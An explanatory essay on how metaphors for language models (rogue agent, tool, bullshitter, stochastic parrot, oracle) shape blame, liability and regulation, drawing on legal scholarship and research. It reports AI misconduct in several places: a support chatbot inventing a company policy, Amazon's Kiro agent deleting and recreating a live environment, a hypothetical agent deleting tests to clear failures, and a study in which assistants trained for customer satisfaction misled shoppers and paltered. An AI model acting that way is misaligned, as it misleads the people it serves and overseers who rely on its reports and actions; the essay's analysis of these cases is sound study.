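# Metaphors for language models and their effects on regulation, blame and public views of risk

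## How a metaphor can affect policy

Large language models are computer programs that produce text, and people tend to explain them by comparing them to something older, such as a parrot, an oracle, a tool, an employee or a friend. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists study these comparisons because each involves assumptions about what the program can do, what might go wrong and who should be held responsible. Legislators and judges make similar comparisons when they apply old rules to a new technology.

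In April 2025, customers of Cursor, a programming assistant from the company Anysphere, found that the software logged them out when they switched devices. Some wrote to customer support, where a chatbot called "Sam" replied by email that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. No such policy existed. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), an article in *Fortune*, used a phrase for an agent who had orders and broke them. Michael Truell, Anysphere's co-founder, described the chatbot as one would describe equipment, calling the email an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and saying that the company was looking into a bug behind the logouts.

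Both descriptions fit the facts, but they lead readers to blame different parties. If the AI "went rogue", the chatbot looks like the wrongdoer and Anysphere looks like an employer guilty at most of poor supervision. If a support bot gave an incorrect response, there is no wrongdoer inside the software, and readers look instead to the people who put it in charge of the inbox and let it pass as Sam. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, took this second view, saying that an AI system cannot take responsibility for its mistakes, so the company has to. The wording doesn't fully determine whom a reader blames, though, since Goldman wrote the piece as a warning to companies even with the "rogue" description.

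Companies care about such wording. In December 2025 a service of Amazon's cloud business went down after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, relaying the *Financial Times*, said that Kiro "determine[d]" that it needed to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed "user error", namely badly configured access controls, and said that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. Its remedies fit that explanation. Among other safeguards, a colleague must now review access to live systems. Anyone who thinks that Kiro made a bad decision would also want to know how Amazon tested it. Because the user was Amazon's own engineer, the phrase "user error" keeps the fault within the company but shifts it away from a product that the company sells.

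### What a language model does

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers produce the function through pre-training rather than by writing rules by hand. They run the model over an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm improves its predictions by adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts act on one another.

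A model at this stage continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions well, so developers train it further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, describes the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is right. The model still produces one word at a time, but the probabilities now depend on which outputs were rewarded as well as on what people wrote on the internet. "It only predicts the next word" describes the mechanism correctly but leaves out the influence of these rewards.

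ChatGPT is a system that combines models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. Software can also let a model use tools. The model writes a command as text, and the software carries it out and returns the result as more text for the model to continue. Developers call a system an AI agent when it plans and acts in this way towards a goal, often one that a user has set. The developer is the firm that builds the model, the deployer offers it in a service, and the user operates it. A shop that deploys a support chatbot may well be using another company's model.

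An invented login policy is the kind of error to expect from a language model. In customer-service writing, a complaint about a sudden change is often followed by an explanation that mentions a policy, and the prediction step includes no check that the policy exists. A deployer can reduce the risk by connecting the system to the company's real policies or by having a person read the replies. The common word for such errors, "hallucination", is a metaphor taken from human perception. Nerlich's overview of recent research, *Metaphors for AI*, gives it as an example of a word that shifts blame from developers to models.

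### How a comparison carries an inference

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another. In *AI is Like…*, a review of metaphors in AI policy, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2023) notes that an analogy, strictly speaking, is also meant to predict or explain. He treats the two together, since people seem to process them in similar ways, and the difference matters little for policy.

George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, whose work underlies much of this research, describe a metaphor as a mapping from a familiar thing (the source domain) to the thing to be understood (the target domain). For example, people talk of "attacking" and "defending" positions because they understand argument through war. In Nerlich's chatbot example, someone who says that Claude came up with a great idea is mapping human thought onto a program.

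A metaphor suggests conclusions about its subject, but we can't tell from the metaphor alone which of them are sound. If Sam is like an employee, then Anysphere is like the employer, and the text that sets up the bot is like a manager's instructions. Employers answer for what their staff do at work, so Anysphere should answer for Sam, which seems reasonable. But an employee who invents a policy usually knows that she is inventing it, so the same comparison also suggests that Sam lied, and that claim would need separate evidence.

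To frame a subject is to present it so that some features and remedies stand out over others. A metaphor is one way to do this, and a choice of statistics is another. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, a summary of Maas's work, contrasts two descriptions of AI. People who call it a "black box" stress that nobody can see how it works, while those who call it an "organism" treat its development and mechanism as things researchers can discover. A legislator who thinks of AI as a black box might demand disclosure, while one who thinks of it as an organism might fund research.

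Anthropomorphic language attributes human abilities or traits to a system, using words such as "thinks" or "decides". People often don't notice the comparison, as with "determined" in the account of the Kiro outage.

### Kinds of harm and kinds of liability

Calling a system a rogue also suggests a different danger from calling it a faulty machine. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write thousands of scam emails. Misalignment is harm that arises because a system pursues goals or means that its developers and users did not intend, as when a programmer asks a coding agent to get rid of test failures and it deletes the tests. Sam's email fits neither well, because nobody meant harm and a false statement is weak evidence that a system was pursuing anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates malicious use from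 malfunctions, and under malfunctions it lists ordinary unreliability separately from loss of control. Saying that the system "went rogue" makes ordinary unreliability sound like loss of control.

Three legal grounds for making someone pay for harm come up constantly with AI. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that injures somebody, as when a doctor gives advice that no competent doctor would give. Product liability makes a manufacturer or seller answer for a defective product, such as a kettle whose bad wiring burns its buyer, in some cases without proof of carelessness. Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, as a delivery firm does when its driver hits a cyclist on the job. Comparing a language model to a product leads naturally to product liability, and comparing it to an employee leads naturally to vicarious liability. Negligence depends less on any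 comparison, because the court can look directly at what the people involved did.

Schneier and Sanders (2026) compare AI to an employee in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*. They argue that a company would be liable for mistakes in summaries written by people it hired, so it should also be liable when it uses AI to write them. They call AI agents "agents of the person or organization that deploys them", using "agent" in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf and whose acts bind that other. When people talk about an agent going rogue, they mean almost the opposite, something that acts on its own. Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and lost. The word "agent" can therefore imply that the machine is responsible or that the company behind it is, and a speaker may switch between the two senses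 without noticing.

### Five stages at which a metaphor can act

Maas distinguishes five points at which a metaphor can make a difference, beginning long before any law exists.

Metaphors can have an effect as early as the innovation stage. By one account that Maas cites, talk of the electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped to keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its EV1. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, an anti-American campaign in the early 1950s condemned cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, as bourgeois pseudoscience. Official philosophers rejected the comparison of man and machine, and Soviet researchers came to see computers as "tools to think with" rather than "thinking machines". The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987, when the US defence research agency DARPA was already four years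 into a billion-dollar programme to build "machines that think". But the campaign might have set the field back regardless of which metaphors people used for computers.

A metaphor can next affect who studies a technology's impacts, because it attracts some disciplines more than others. Scholars who compared software code to legal text made it easier for lawyers to study what code means and does in society, beyond how it works. A metaphor can then affect the regulatory agenda, the list of problems that lawmakers take up. Campaigners helped to get blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines banned by emphasizing the injuries they cause. The same approach has been less effective in the campaign against "killer robots".

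When officials choose how to regulate an AI system, calling it a "product" makes product-safety law seem the natural choice. Maas objects that such law can miss risks that arise during development and is poorly suited to dealing with harm to fundamental rights. He also warns against overestimating the effect of a metaphor. In a 2011 experiment he cites, changing the metaphor for crime shifted people's preferences, but a majority still favored law-and-order measures.

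The last stage is legislation and court rulings. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their pictures. Others replied that the models keep no such copies and are closer to an "art inspector" who takes every possible measurement of a painting. The collage metaphor suggests copyright infringement, while the inspector metaphor suggests fair use or no copyright question at all. The metaphors reflect a factual dispute about what a model stores, and a court can hear evidence on that. The influence of a comparison is easiest to see in court rulings, at least in common-law countries, because judges there decide new cases partly by their likeness to old ones and give their reasons in writing, whereas at the earlier stages a historian mostly has to infer that influence.

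### The internet as a battlefield

The American military's use of the word "cyberspace" is one of the better-documented cases. Military planners call land, sea, air and space "domains", meaning the settings in which forces fight. In the 2000s they began to treat the internet and connected systems as another domain. William Lynn, then deputy defense secretary, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that cyberspace was "a new domain of warfare". The U.S. Air Force's *Deputy defense secretary outlines protections for information* reports that on another occasion Lynn argued that the country needs "freedom of movement online", just as it needs freedom of navigation at sea.

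Comparing the internet to the sea makes protecting movement online look like a job for the armed forces, because navies keep sea lanes open. But much of the internet consists of cables, servers and software that private companies own. Someone who compared it to plumbing or public health would have thought first of engineers, inspectors and civilian agencies.

In *What's in a Name?* (2020), the political scientist Jordan Branch traces the term "cyberspace domain" through US strategy and doctrine. Branch calls it a foundational metaphor, one that a label implies without anyone stating it. An official can say "the cyberspace domain" without having to argue that a computer network resembles an ocean. Branch finds that this language was essential to the growth of the military's role in cybersecurity, and that particular interests inside the Department of Defense used it to support the creation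 of US Cyber Command, the military's headquarters for operations on computer networks.

The order of events is compatible with the metaphor having affected policy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff issued a military strategy for cyberspace operations in 2006. General Keith Alexander published an article on "warfighting in cyberspace" in 2007 and went on to lead Cyber Command, which opened in May 2010. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Releases First Strategy for Operating in Cyberspace* shows the idea applied in a plan to treat cyberspace as an operational domain and to train and equip forces for it.

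It is harder to judge how much the metaphor did by itself. People who wanted a new command had reason to favour language that supported one, and they might have found other arguments. Picturing the internet as a place also did not have to lead to a military conclusion. The activist John Perry Barlow's *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996) starts from the same picture and concludes that governments have no authority there. Branch's evidence makes a good case that the word was useful to one side of an argument inside the government, but it is weaker support for the idea that the word would have led to Cyber Command no matter who used it.

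Some military writers think the inference was bad. The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain* calls the classification "fatally flawed", partly because it puts cyber operations into "too small a box". Ideas from physical warfare, such as deterrence, can fit cyberspace poorly. A threat to retaliate works only if the defender can tell who attacked, which is usually easier with a column of tanks than with an intrusion into a network.

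### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on AI metaphors often switch between the claims that metaphors reflect what people believe, that they change what people believe, and that they change the law. Evidence for one of these claims seldom supports the others.

Someone who calls a chatbot a thief probably distrusted chatbots already and chose a word to match. A survey can show that people who use unflattering metaphors also report less trust, but not whether the metaphor or the distrust came first. To find out whether a metaphor changes people's minds, researchers have to assign descriptions at random and compare the groups. Even a clear difference wouldn't show how long the effect lasts, or whether it persists after people hear a rival description or use the product daily.

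Evidence that a metaphor affected the law can be found in statutes, rulings and the records of how officials arrived at them. Researchers look for the step where the metaphor influenced the reasoning and ask whether the result would have been the same without it. This is often hard to answer, because a judge can decide a case on the facts and choose a fitting metaphor afterwards.

A metaphor can also have one of these effects without the others. The cyberspace case took place among officials, and Branch's argument does not depend on how the public pictured the internet. Conversely, a headline about a rogue chatbot might make many readers angry at the software without changing Anysphere's legal position.

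## The bullshitter and the stochastic parrot

Academics proposed two of the best-known metaphors for language models, the bullshitter and the stochastic parrot, because they thought the public had too high an opinion of chatbots. Other academics then criticized these metaphors.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, argue that "bullshit" describes a language model's output better than the usual word, "hallucination". They use "bullshit" in the technical sense that Harry Frankfurt gave it in his essay *On Bullshit*. They think the choice of word matters outside philosophy too, because investors, officials and the public mostly learn about these systems through metaphors rather than the mathematics.

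### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

Frankfurt explained bullshit by contrasting it with lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter doesn't bother. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints a passage in which Frankfurt writes that the truth of a bullshitter's statements is "of no central interest to him", and that this is what he hides. For example, a student who talks confidently in class without having done the reading may well say some true things, but he conceals that he isn't trying to get it right.

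This account combines indifference to truth with an attempt to hide that indifference, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater separate the two. They call it soft bullshit when a speaker is merely indifferent to truth, and hard bullshit when he also intends to mislead the audience about his aims.

In "ChatGPT is bullshit", Hicks, Humphries and Slater are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit. If it has no intentions, it doesn't intend to tell the truth. If it has some, its design suggests that it intends to write what a person would plausibly write, which need not be true. Either way, it is indifferent to truth. To the objection that a rock is also indifferent to truth but isn't a bullshitter, they answer that rocks don't produce sentences that look like statements of fact.

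"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues more tentatively that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit. Developers refined ChatGPT, in a process rather like breeding, until it was good at sounding like a person in conversation. Some philosophers think that a history of selection can give a thing a purpose, as the heart has the purpose of pumping blood. If ChatGPT has a purpose in this sense, it is to seem like somebody with beliefs to share. That would mislead people about what they are dealing with, as Frankfurt's bullshitter does.

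They also allow that the bullshitter may be the user. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT doesn't much care whether it is accurate, but wants the teacher to think that someone cared. On Language Log, the linguist Mark Liberman calls chatbots "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", which also allows for a human bullshitter. People who agree on the word can therefore still disagree about whether it applies to the chatbot or the person using it.

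### The case against "hallucination"

On the standard definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the hearer to believe. Hicks, Humphries and Slater doubt that ChatGPT has beliefs it means to share or hide, so they don't think that it lies. In *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, they also reject the word "hallucination". When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his eyesight has failed, but it is normally reliable because it connects him to the world. A language model, they argue, produces false sentences by the same process as true ones, so a false sentence isn't a failure of that kind. They reject "confabulation", the filling of a gap in memory with an invented story, for a similar reason, because it suggests that something unusual happens only when the answer is wrong.

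If Sam hallucinated the login policy, Sam's other emails to Cursor customers are probably fine. But if Sam was bullshitting, it wrote the correct emails the same way as the false one, so customers have a reason to check them all.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater think that the term "hallucination" misleads policymakers. They argue that it encourages exaggerated ideas of what the systems can do, may alarm people needlessly, and leads engineers to the wrong fix. Anyone who thinks that a system misperceives the world will try to connect it to a source of information such as a database or a search engine. They report that such attempts had worked poorly, because a model can send the database the wrong query or garble the reply. But that is a claim about engineering in 2024, and the choice of metaphor can't settle whether it is true.

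In the magazine article, the three philosophers argue that if people attribute agency to the program, "we may shift blame away from those using ChatGPT, or its programmers". A hallucination happens to somebody, and we don't usually hold people responsible for having one. The word therefore presents the chatbot as a kind of patient and leaves out the firm that deployed it.

I find this a plausible account of what the word suggests, but a bullshitter is also a person, and more blameworthy than someone who hallucinates.

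The phrase "bullshit machine" directs readers' attention to the manufacturer, but mostly because of the word "machine". Fast Company's summary of the argument for a general audience describes models as "more concerned with sounding truthy" than with being correct, which again gives the software a motive. The philosophers also offer no experiment showing that the choice of word changes whom readers blame.

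### Replies from other philosophers

In *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, Pantsar and Fabry (2024) reject "hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit". Using Lakoff and Johnson's theory of metaphor, they argue that a comparison can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can say which parts correspond, or because the thing meant to explain the other is itself unclear. "Life is hell" fails in the last way, since most people understand life better than hell.

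They think "hallucination" fails on all these counts. Researchers disagree about what hallucinations are. Hallucinating requires conscious perception, and there is no evidence that chatbots have any. It is also an error of perception, whereas a chatbot's error occurs in producing language, which psychologists class as a kind of action. Confabulation, in the memory sense, requires a personal past to misremember.

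Pantsar and Fabry object to the term "bullshit" because ChatGPT isn't engaged in any activity and has no agenda. This objection is weak against soft bullshit, which requires only that the speaker not intend to mislead anyone about an agenda, since a thing without an agenda meets that condition. Their objection to hard bullshit is better. The definition requires an intention to mislead, and Hicks, Humphries and Slater show at most that people can usefully describe ChatGPT as if it had one. When they turn to what ChatGPT's makers designed it to do, they are discussing the company's intentions rather than the chatbot's.

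Pantsar and Fabry would rather people said "inaccurate", "factually incorrect" or "wrong" instead of "hallucination". They note that OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its GPT-4 technical report that "hallucination" may suggest a human-like system, but kept using the word. They suspect a commercial motive, since the word can disguise a weakness in the product.

Their standard may be too strict, though. They accept "I'm a little rusty today" as a good metaphor for the mind, even though minds can't literally rust, so a deep difference between two things can't by itself make a metaphor bad. The word "inaccurate" also leaves out the Glasgow philosophers' main point, that an accurate answer may have come about in the same way as an inaccurate one.

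David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) raise a different objection. According to Wyatt's lecture slides, *Output first*, they agree that language models sometimes produce bullshit but want to judge it by the output rather than the speaker's attitude. They argue that calling models wholly indifferent to the truth is misleading, because developers now fine-tune them for correctness and such models appear to track the truth to some extent. The comparison with a human bullshitter also fits badly, because the human could have cared about the truth. And if indifference is what makes something bullshit, then everything a model writes is bullshit, including the good parts.

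Wyatt illustrates that last problem with two requests. When asked for five recent articles on a topic in philosophy, ChatGPT supplied five that don't exist. When asked to review a draft paper as a harsh referee, Claude found real flaws that the writer had missed. Hardly anyone would call the second answer bullshit, but on the Glasgow account it is. Wyatt proposes that a statement offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. This definition classifies both answers correctly, but a careful scientist's honest mistake would also count as bullshit if it were useless, which isn't what Frankfurt meant by the word.

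Fisher (2024) takes a middle position in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, arguing that models can bullshit but need not. On this account, a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Suitable guardrails can prevent this, so whether a particular model bullshits depends on how its developers built it and is partly an empirical question.

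### Measuring indifference to truth

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure it. They wanted to know whether a model's statements depend on what the model itself treats as likely. To estimate that, they put a multiple-choice question to the model and read off the probability that it gave to the answer "true". Call this number *p*. They then recorded whether the model's actual reply presented the statement as true (*y* = 1) or false (*y* = 0). Their Bullshit Index is

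BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y* over many statements.

Suppose a model gives half of a set of statements a 90% chance of being true and the other half 10%. If it affirms only the likely ones, *r* is 1 and the index is 0. If it affirms only the unlikely ones, *r* is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar also keeps track of the truth. If it affirms half of each group, *r* is 0 and the index is 1, so the index separates liars from Frankfurt's bullshitters, who are indifferent to the truth.

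The index also partly supports the term "hallucination". A model may assign a high probability to a false claim and report it faithfully. Liang and colleagues call this an honest-mistake hallucination, and it scores low on the index. The error is in the model's estimate of the world rather than in its report, so the case is closer to Macbeth's dagger than the Glasgow philosophers allow.

The main experiment simulated a shop where an AI assistant helped a customer who wanted a certain feature, such as 5G in a phone. In each of 3,600 scenarios, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or left this unclear. The researchers compared Meta's Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which in this case rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

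Before this training, Llama-3-8b told customers that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where its information showed the opposite, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information. Afterwards, the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%. The Bullshit Index, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285. The probabilities that the researchers read from the model did not become inaccurate to the same extent. They remained fairly accurate, but the model's answers depended on them much less. More than 80% of its responses earned the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase.

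Liang and colleagues also counted rhetorical tricks. The most harmful was paltering, or misleading people with true statements, as when a seller praises a fund's past returns and leaves out its risks. It became 57.8% more frequent in the shop, and the associated loss to the customer nearly doubled. These counts are less reliable than the results on product features because another language model did the labelling, and people who tried the same task agreed with one another only slightly more often than by chance. The AI judge did match the majority view 70% to 90% of the time.

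The experiment supports part of the Glasgow argument by showing that a chatbot can have information and answer without regard to it. It undermines the part that attributes this indifference to predicting the next word. If prediction were the cause, the earlier model should have been indifferent too, but its answers tracked its information fairly well, and most of the indifference appeared after training with a particular reward. Supplying real information also made a large difference to the earlier model, which counts against the claim that connecting a system to facts is the wrong way to fix it. Both models are small and old, and a developer who rewards accuracy along with satisfaction might get a different result.

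The findings also bear on who is to blame, because the developer chooses the reward and the deployer writes the instructions. When the researchers told assistants to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, every kind of bullshit they measured became more common. Unsupported claims rose by about 26 percentage points in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even so, Liang and colleagues describe AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense. They contrast this with the view of Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who locate the bullshit in the designers' intent because they think an AI system has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. The second view is more useful for assigning blame, whether or not it is right about AI systems' beliefs.

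### Form without meaning

The parrot metaphor came before the bullshitter metaphor. In 2021 Bender, Gebru and colleagues, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training data, using probabilities about how they combine, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They had in mind BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which developers had trained mainly to predict text.

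The argument relies on a distinction between form and meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as letters on a page. Meaning connects form to something outside language, including what the speaker wants to get across. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the difference in 2020 with a thought experiment about a clever octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable, and the octopus taps it. Eventually it learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus can't give useful advice, because it has never seen a bear or a stick and has only had access to form.

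The other half of the argument is that readers supply some of the coherence they find in a chatbot's text. When people talk, each works out what the other knows and intends, and this is so automatic that they do it when reading a chatbot's text too. Bender and colleagues therefore worried about misplaced trust. One of their examples was a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into a call for violence. Because the translation was fluent, the police had no sign from its wording that they should check it.

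"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also listed other harms. Text from the internet over-represents people who are young, well-off and from rich countries, and models reproduce the prejudices in it. Developers gathered more text than they could document, so nobody could say what was in it or be held responsible for it. Training used a great deal of energy, and the paper asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to bear the environmental harm from ever larger models for English.

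### Parrots and theorems

Many people who now use the phrase mean something stronger, that a language model can only rearrange what it has read and so can't do anything very difficult. Mathematics is a good test of this, because a proof is right or wrong and a computer can check it.

In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with reinforcement learning, solved three of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six new problems, a gold-medal score, with proofs written in ordinary English. The organisers choose problems that contestants should not have seen before, so copying an old answer would not have been enough.

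Somebody already knows the solutions to Olympiad problems. The results of AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, are harder to explain as parroting. Language models propose programs, and other software tests them and keeps the best. The system found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) with complex entries in 48 multiplications, one fewer than applying Volker Strassen's well-known 1969 method twice. A system that could only repeat published work would probably have offered Strassen's method.

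The inference from "parrot" to "limited ability" is wrong, at least for current systems doing mathematics. These results may recombine known techniques, but so does much of the mathematics that people do, and if recombination can produce results like these, it no longer implies that a system's ability is limited.

The claim about meaning is harder to test. Bender and Koller could be right about the octopus and "stochastic parrot" could still be the wrong label for a system from 2026, because today's systems have been rewarded for correct answers, a kind of feedback the octopus never got. A defender of the label could reply that formal proof is where a system that handles only form has the best chance of succeeding, because Lean accepts or rejects strings of symbols by rule, whatever they mean. But a policymaker doesn't have to settle whether these systems understand anything. Either way,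 someone who ignored the possibility of misuse or misalignment on the grounds that a parrot can't do research would have misjudged the risk.

These results also don't show that chatbots are reliable in general. There is no equivalent of a proof checker for claims about a company's login policy. A model that can prove a theorem may still make up a refund rule, and the person who receives it has no easy way to find out.

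Most of the concerns in the 2021 paper still hold, because they didn't depend on models having little ability. A model that is excellent at analysis can still absorb prejudice from its training data, and its developer can still be unable to say what the data contained. Better output doesn't reduce electricity use. Misplaced trust may even get worse, since people check less when a system is usually right. The paper's call for research directions beyond ever larger models has aged less well, insofar as it assumed that scale would yield only better imitation. Even that call was partly right, since training models with rewards for correct answers was a change of direction.

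### The rules that each metaphor favours

The parrot metaphor draws attention to training data. Bender and colleagues recommended that developers weigh environmental impact and financial cost first, curate and document their datasets instead of "ingesting everything on the web", and consider before building a system whether it fits their goals and the people it will affect. A legislator who followed this advice would probably require firms to disclose their training data and energy use. Those rules cover what happens before release and do little for a customer who has received a false answer.

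Calling a model's errors "hallucinations" implies that they are lapses in a basically sound system, which supports treating them as a technical problem by funding research, measuring error rates and giving developers time. Calling them "bullshit" supports placing obligations on whoever profits from the model's indifference to truth. It also makes warning labels look inadequate, since a firm that trained a system to please its users can't easily claim that the errors were accidents.

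In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell propose a general legal duty for providers of language models to tell the truth. They found that European law imposes such duties only in limited areas. They use the term "careless speech" for answers that sound confident and helpful but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. They worry less about any single falsehood than about the gradual damage that many small ones do to science, education and public debate. Their precedents include the duties of scientists, teachers and libraries, and a German ruling against Google over defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

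"Careless" is close to "indifferent to truth", but it suits a court better because carelessness is a familiar legal idea. A judge can ask whether a company took enough care without deciding whether its chatbot has intentions, so Pantsar and Fabry's objections don't apply to the proposal. A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to decide what counts as true. This is easy for a login policy but hard for a disputed question in history or economics. On such questions, a legal duty could give a regulator power over what chatbots tell millions of people. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell want open, democratic processes to help align models with the truth, which would reduce this danger but not remove it.

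Such a duty would also have to cover misleading omissions, as consumer law in many countries already does for human sellers. In the shop experiment, the practice that harmed customers most was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A regulator who counted only false sentences would pass an assistant that praised a fund's returns without mentioning the risk.

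## Oracle, tool, agent and companion

Critics of language models came up with the metaphors of the bullshitter and the parrot. The people who build, sell and use the systems more often call them tools, agents and companions. Both groups talk of oracles, which some writers hope for and others warn against. With all four metaphors in this section, it matters who is in control, because that affects who should have stopped whatever went wrong.

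Maas's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies for AI, along with the policy questions that each tends to raise for officials. It groups the analogies by what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for and what side effects it has. "Agent" comes under how AI works, "tool" under how people relate to it and "companion" under what they use it for, so one system can be all three at once. "Oracle" has no entry, though "advisor" and "supernatural entity" come close. Maas drew the policy questions from the literature and from argument, and didn't measure whether, for example, an official who hears "companion" starts to think about privacy.

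### The oracle

The ancient Greeks took questions to oracles, above all the one at Delphi, where a priestess spoke for the god Apollo. Herodotus writes that the oracle told King Croesus he would destroy a great empire if he attacked Persia. Croesus attacked and lost his own empire. When he complained, the priestess replied that he should have asked which empire the god meant.

In writing about AI, "oracle" has a technical sense, which concerns what a system can do, and an everyday sense, an authority whose answers people believe. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom use the technical sense in *Thinking inside the box* (2012), where an Oracle AI is one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They were considering a future system more intelligent than any person, with goals that might be flawed. If it could only answer questions, people would still make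 every decision about how to use the answers. They concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but could still be dangerous.

Bostrom took the idea further in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, he distinguishes an oracle from a genie, which carries out a command and waits for the next, and from a sovereign, which acts by itself towards goals that may be long-term. A pocket calculator is already an oracle for arithmetic. Bostrom warns that ranking the three by safety is less straightforward than it seems, though the oracle looks safest. People can misuse an oracle that works perfectly, for instance by asking it how to make a nerve agent.

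*Superintelligence 15* also quotes an older objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, to the idea that an AI which only answers questions would need no goals. To answer a hard question, a system has to decide what to look up and pick one answer out of a vast number of possible ones, and Yudkowsky thinks this already takes goals. The objection is more persuasive for a system that gathers its own information than for a calculator.

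It is also easy to turn a system that answers questions into one that acts. Bostrom notes that an oracle, a genie and a sovereign could each more or less replace the others. If somebody asks an oracle which command will delete a database, and connects its answers to a computer that carries them out, the result is much like a genie. Developers turn a language model into an agent in roughly this way. The people who deploy a model therefore decide whether it only answers questions, and they can quickly reverse that decision.

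*Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) describes a case at Texas A&M University in May 2023 in which several final-year students learned that they couldn't graduate. A teacher had pasted their assignments into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT wrongly answered that it had, as it does even for passages from *Crime and Punishment*. It had no access to its past output and no means of recognising machine-written text, which the teacher could have quickly discovered by testing it on his own writing. ChatGPT only answered questions, so it met the technical definition of an oracle, but the harm came from the teacher treating it as an oracle in the everyday sense, a source that must know the answer.

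People who use the word in this sense are often warning against such belief. In *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, Pope Leo XIV (2026) criticized "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI as an all-knowing friend or an oracle for every kind of advice. He thinks this reliance weakens people's ability to think for themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) found a more hopeful version among scientists. They identify "AI as Oracle" as one of several visions that appeal to researchers because of the prospect of productivity and objectivity. Messeri and Crockett fear that researchers will come to believe they understand more about the world than they do. Both worries apply even if the answers are correct. For example, a scientist who accepted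 correct answers could still lose track of why they were correct.

Mishra and Henriksen (2026), in *The Mirror and the Black Box*, explain why people believe language models so readily. Fluency on a difficult subject usually takes a person years of study, so listeners reasonably treat it as a sign of expertise. A language model can be just as fluent on a subject where it is unreliable. They call such features "honest non-signals" because the fluency is real but isn't evidence of the understanding it would indicate in a person. They also argue that words like "oracle" hide a system's current limits and its dependence on human data and infrastructure.

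People who think of a chatbot as a false oracle will probably blame users for believing it, as Delphi blamed Croesus, and tell them to check what they read. Leo XIV recommends checking, along with AI literacy lessons, but he also asks developers to be open about how they design their models. Checking is good advice, but if it is the only remedy, a developer who trained a model to sound confident does not have to do anything.

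### The tool

In the same message, the Pope urges people to treat AI systems as tools. Amazon similarly compared Kiro to any other developer tool. Calling something a tool implies that a person decides what it does and that it has no purposes of its own, so blame falls on whoever used it badly, or on the manufacturer if it was defective. Maas's entry for "tool" lists questions of reliability and engineering. His atlas also has entries for AI as a tool of criminals, a tool for concentrating power and a tool for resisting it. These further entries focus on the person using the tool, so the word is well suited to thinking about misuse.

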